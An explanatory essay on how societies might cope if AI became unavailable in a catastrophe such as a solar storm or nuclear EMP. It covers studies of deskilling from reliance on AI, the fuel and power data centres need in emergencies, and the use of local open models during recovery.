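A severe solar storm threatens the power supply first. The sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field if it reaches us. The disturbance drives electric currents through long power lines and into the transformers at their ends. In March 1989 a storm shut down Quebec's grid, and six million people lost power for about nine hours. Scientists think a storm in 1859 was considerably stronger.

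Experts disagree about what a storm like that would do today. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that it could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years, depending largely on how many spare transformers were available. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, thought the most likely bad outcome was that the grid would shut down, as Quebec's did, before the currents could destroy many transformers. Engineers can restart an undamaged grid in hours or days.

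A data centre with two days of diesel might get through the solar storm the grid's regulators expect, but not the one Lloyd's described. Even if it kept its power, its users might not be able to connect to it. The computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned in 2021 that a strong storm could damage the powered devices that boost signals along undersea cables. The gas from the sun usually takes one to three days to reach Earth, so operators have some time to prepare, and AI could help them decide which equipment to protect.

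Nuclear war is the worst case. Besides destroying cities, a country can explode a nuclear weapon high above its enemy, releasing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electrical equipment over a huge area. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when the power stays off. The model links the electricity grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, because each depends on the others. For example, lorries need diesel, fuel pumps need electricity, and power stations need workers, who need food.

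One model was checked against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied to the United States. A cyberattack on the grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but fair distribution might prevent famine. The model predicts that famine could become widespread if the country took a year to recover from an electromagnetic pulse.

A data centre relies on the same five systems, and in a famine it would be a low priority for fuel. Some data centres in countries far from the fighting might survive, but they couldn't get new parts, and people in the worst-hit places couldn't connect to them.

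### Skills that people stop practising

A society that has used AI for years may cope worse without it than one that never had it. People lose skills they no longer practise, and new staff may never learn them. Organisations also stop training people in the old way of working and throw away the equipment it needs.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

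The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI's help pay less attention without it.

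The study's design can't prove that AI caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres had room for other patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra work might explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that the average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

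Even on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the types of patient. But the drop makes it more plausible that something other than lost skill, such as tired doctors or healthier patients, lowered the rates both with the AI on and with it off.

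A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, counting the patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
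|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last stage, so the trial could have missed a small change.

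Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of attention might wear off once people know that AI is no longer there to help. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to the first days after a cyberattack, and the Norwegian one to the months that follow. Neither study included doctors who had learned the job with AI from the start. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concluded that research has not yet established how large such effects are or how long they last.

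Experiments with simpler tasks have found an immediate effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant, which was removed without warning after about ten minutes. In the first experiment, people who had used AI then solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. However, the researchers had excluded more weak participants from one group than from the other. When they corrected this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

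How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that later performance on logic puzzles depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

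The effect may also build up over months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After the pupils started using AI, their homework marks rose, but they did worse in exams they took without it. The pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the difference may have another cause.

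### When dependence makes a crisis worse

A simple calculation shows when the loss of skills outweighs AI's help. Suppose that AI halves the losses in a crisis when it runs, and that lost skills raise them by 20% when it doesn't. If a is the share of crises in which AI runs, then

average change in losses = −50% × a + 20% × (1 − a)

If AI runs in 95% of pandemics, average losses from pandemics fall by 46.5%. If it runs in only 5% of grid failures, average losses from grid failures rise by 16.5%. AI reduces average losses as long as it runs in more than about 29% of crises. All these numbers are illustrative, and the studies of doctors and pupils can't show whether a 20% rise in losses when AI doesn't run is realistic for a hospital or a power company.

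If pandemics and grid failures would cause equal losses without AI, then AI reduces total losses in this example by 15%. But the risk of collapse could still rise, because a country that could only just get through a year without electricity might not survive one in which its losses were a fifth higher.

If regular training cut the penalty for lost skills from 20% to 5%, losses in grid failures would rise by only about 2%, and AI would be worth having if it ran in at least 9% of crises. Some professions already train like this. In 2013 the US aviation regulator advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, in case satellite navigation fails.

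The Polish study suggests that switching the AI off some of the time isn't enough. The doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, and their results still got worse. If AI was the cause, they would have needed something more, such as regular tests that showed them what they were missing.

### How much AI does an emergency need?

Backup power can't keep a whole large data centre running for long. At typical rates of fuel use, a one-gigawatt site would burn more than six million litres of diesel a day, enough to fill about 200 tanker lorries. In a long blackout, hospitals and water companies would also need that fuel.

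But an emergency may require only a small part of the site. Generating ten megawatts, or 1% of its power, would take about two tankers of fuel a day. Google said in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, ten megawatts would be enough for about a billion questions a day. Research that runs thousands of copies of a model for days would use far more, so operators would have to decide in advance which work to stop. People would also need working networks to send their questions.

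Spreading data centres around the world protects against local disasters if the remaining sites have spare capacity. If ten equal sites share the work and one fails, each of the other nine has to do 11% more. If five fail, the rest have to do twice as much. Companies have little reason to leave half of their expensive chips idle, especially during a shortage, but they could agree to serve hospitals before people making videos. Spreading the sites out helps much less in a worldwide disaster, or when one software fault affects every site.

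The most dependable answer is to use AI before the crisis. If AI helps engineers design a cheap device that keeps the currents from a solar storm out of transformers, the device will work whether or not any AI is running, and it will help protect the electricity that AI needs. A tested emergency plan or a hardier variety of potato would also work without AI. Some solutions prepared in advance need upkeep, because vaccines expire and stored seeds lose their ability to grow. They also work only against dangers that somebody foresaw, so people would still want AI's help with unexpected ones.

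### Could a local model help people rebuild?

Anyone can download an open model and run it without a data centre. In August 2025 OpenAI released one that works on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Running it for four hours might take 200 watt-hours, and a 100-watt solar panel in a sunny place can supply about twice that in a day. The panel would produce much less under the dark skies that follow a nuclear war, so people would need another source of electricity, such as car engines that run on gas from heated wood. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* describes research on using these engines to generate electricity after a catastrophe.

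A model like this is much weaker than the largest ones, but it could still be useful. Suppose a town has lost its water supply and has no chlorine. A printed manual may give only the amount of chlorine to add. A model could suggest making a weak bleach by passing electricity from a car battery through salt water, and adapt the instructions if the town had no suitable metal for the electrodes. It could also translate a foreign manual for a pump or help a nurse diagnose a patient.

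The model's answer about a dose could also be confident but wrong, at a time when nobody could look up the right one. People should therefore store reference books as well. The whole text of English Wikipedia fits on a small memory card, and a model can help people find the right page and understand it. Hong and colleagues' trial of AI help for laboratory novices suggested that good instructions don't replace practical experience. An experienced plumber without AI might restore a town's water sooner than novices with a model on a laptop.

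Nobody could replace the hardware after a collapse without rebuilding much of the chip industry. Suppose a town stores ten laptops, and each has a 10% chance of breaking down in any year. The chance that at least one still works is 73% after 20 years and about 14% after 40. These figures are illustrative and probably generous, since old machines break down more often and damp could ruin all ten at once. Batteries would wear out within a few years, but many laptops can run straight from a power supply. People could also use parts from broken machines to repair others.

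The memory shortage makes even this modest protection more expensive. Engadget reports that Nvidia's most powerful graphics card for home computers now costs more than twice its original suggested price. Motorola's latest Edge phone has half the storage of the previous one, according to Hindustan Times. A town could reduce the cost by buying second-hand laptops now and keeping them somewhere cool and dry.

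A local model would therefore be most valuable in the first years of a recovery, when people were trying to restore water supplies, grow food and treat the sick with whatever they had. They would also need to teach others what worked and write it down, because a handbook on good paper can last for centuries.
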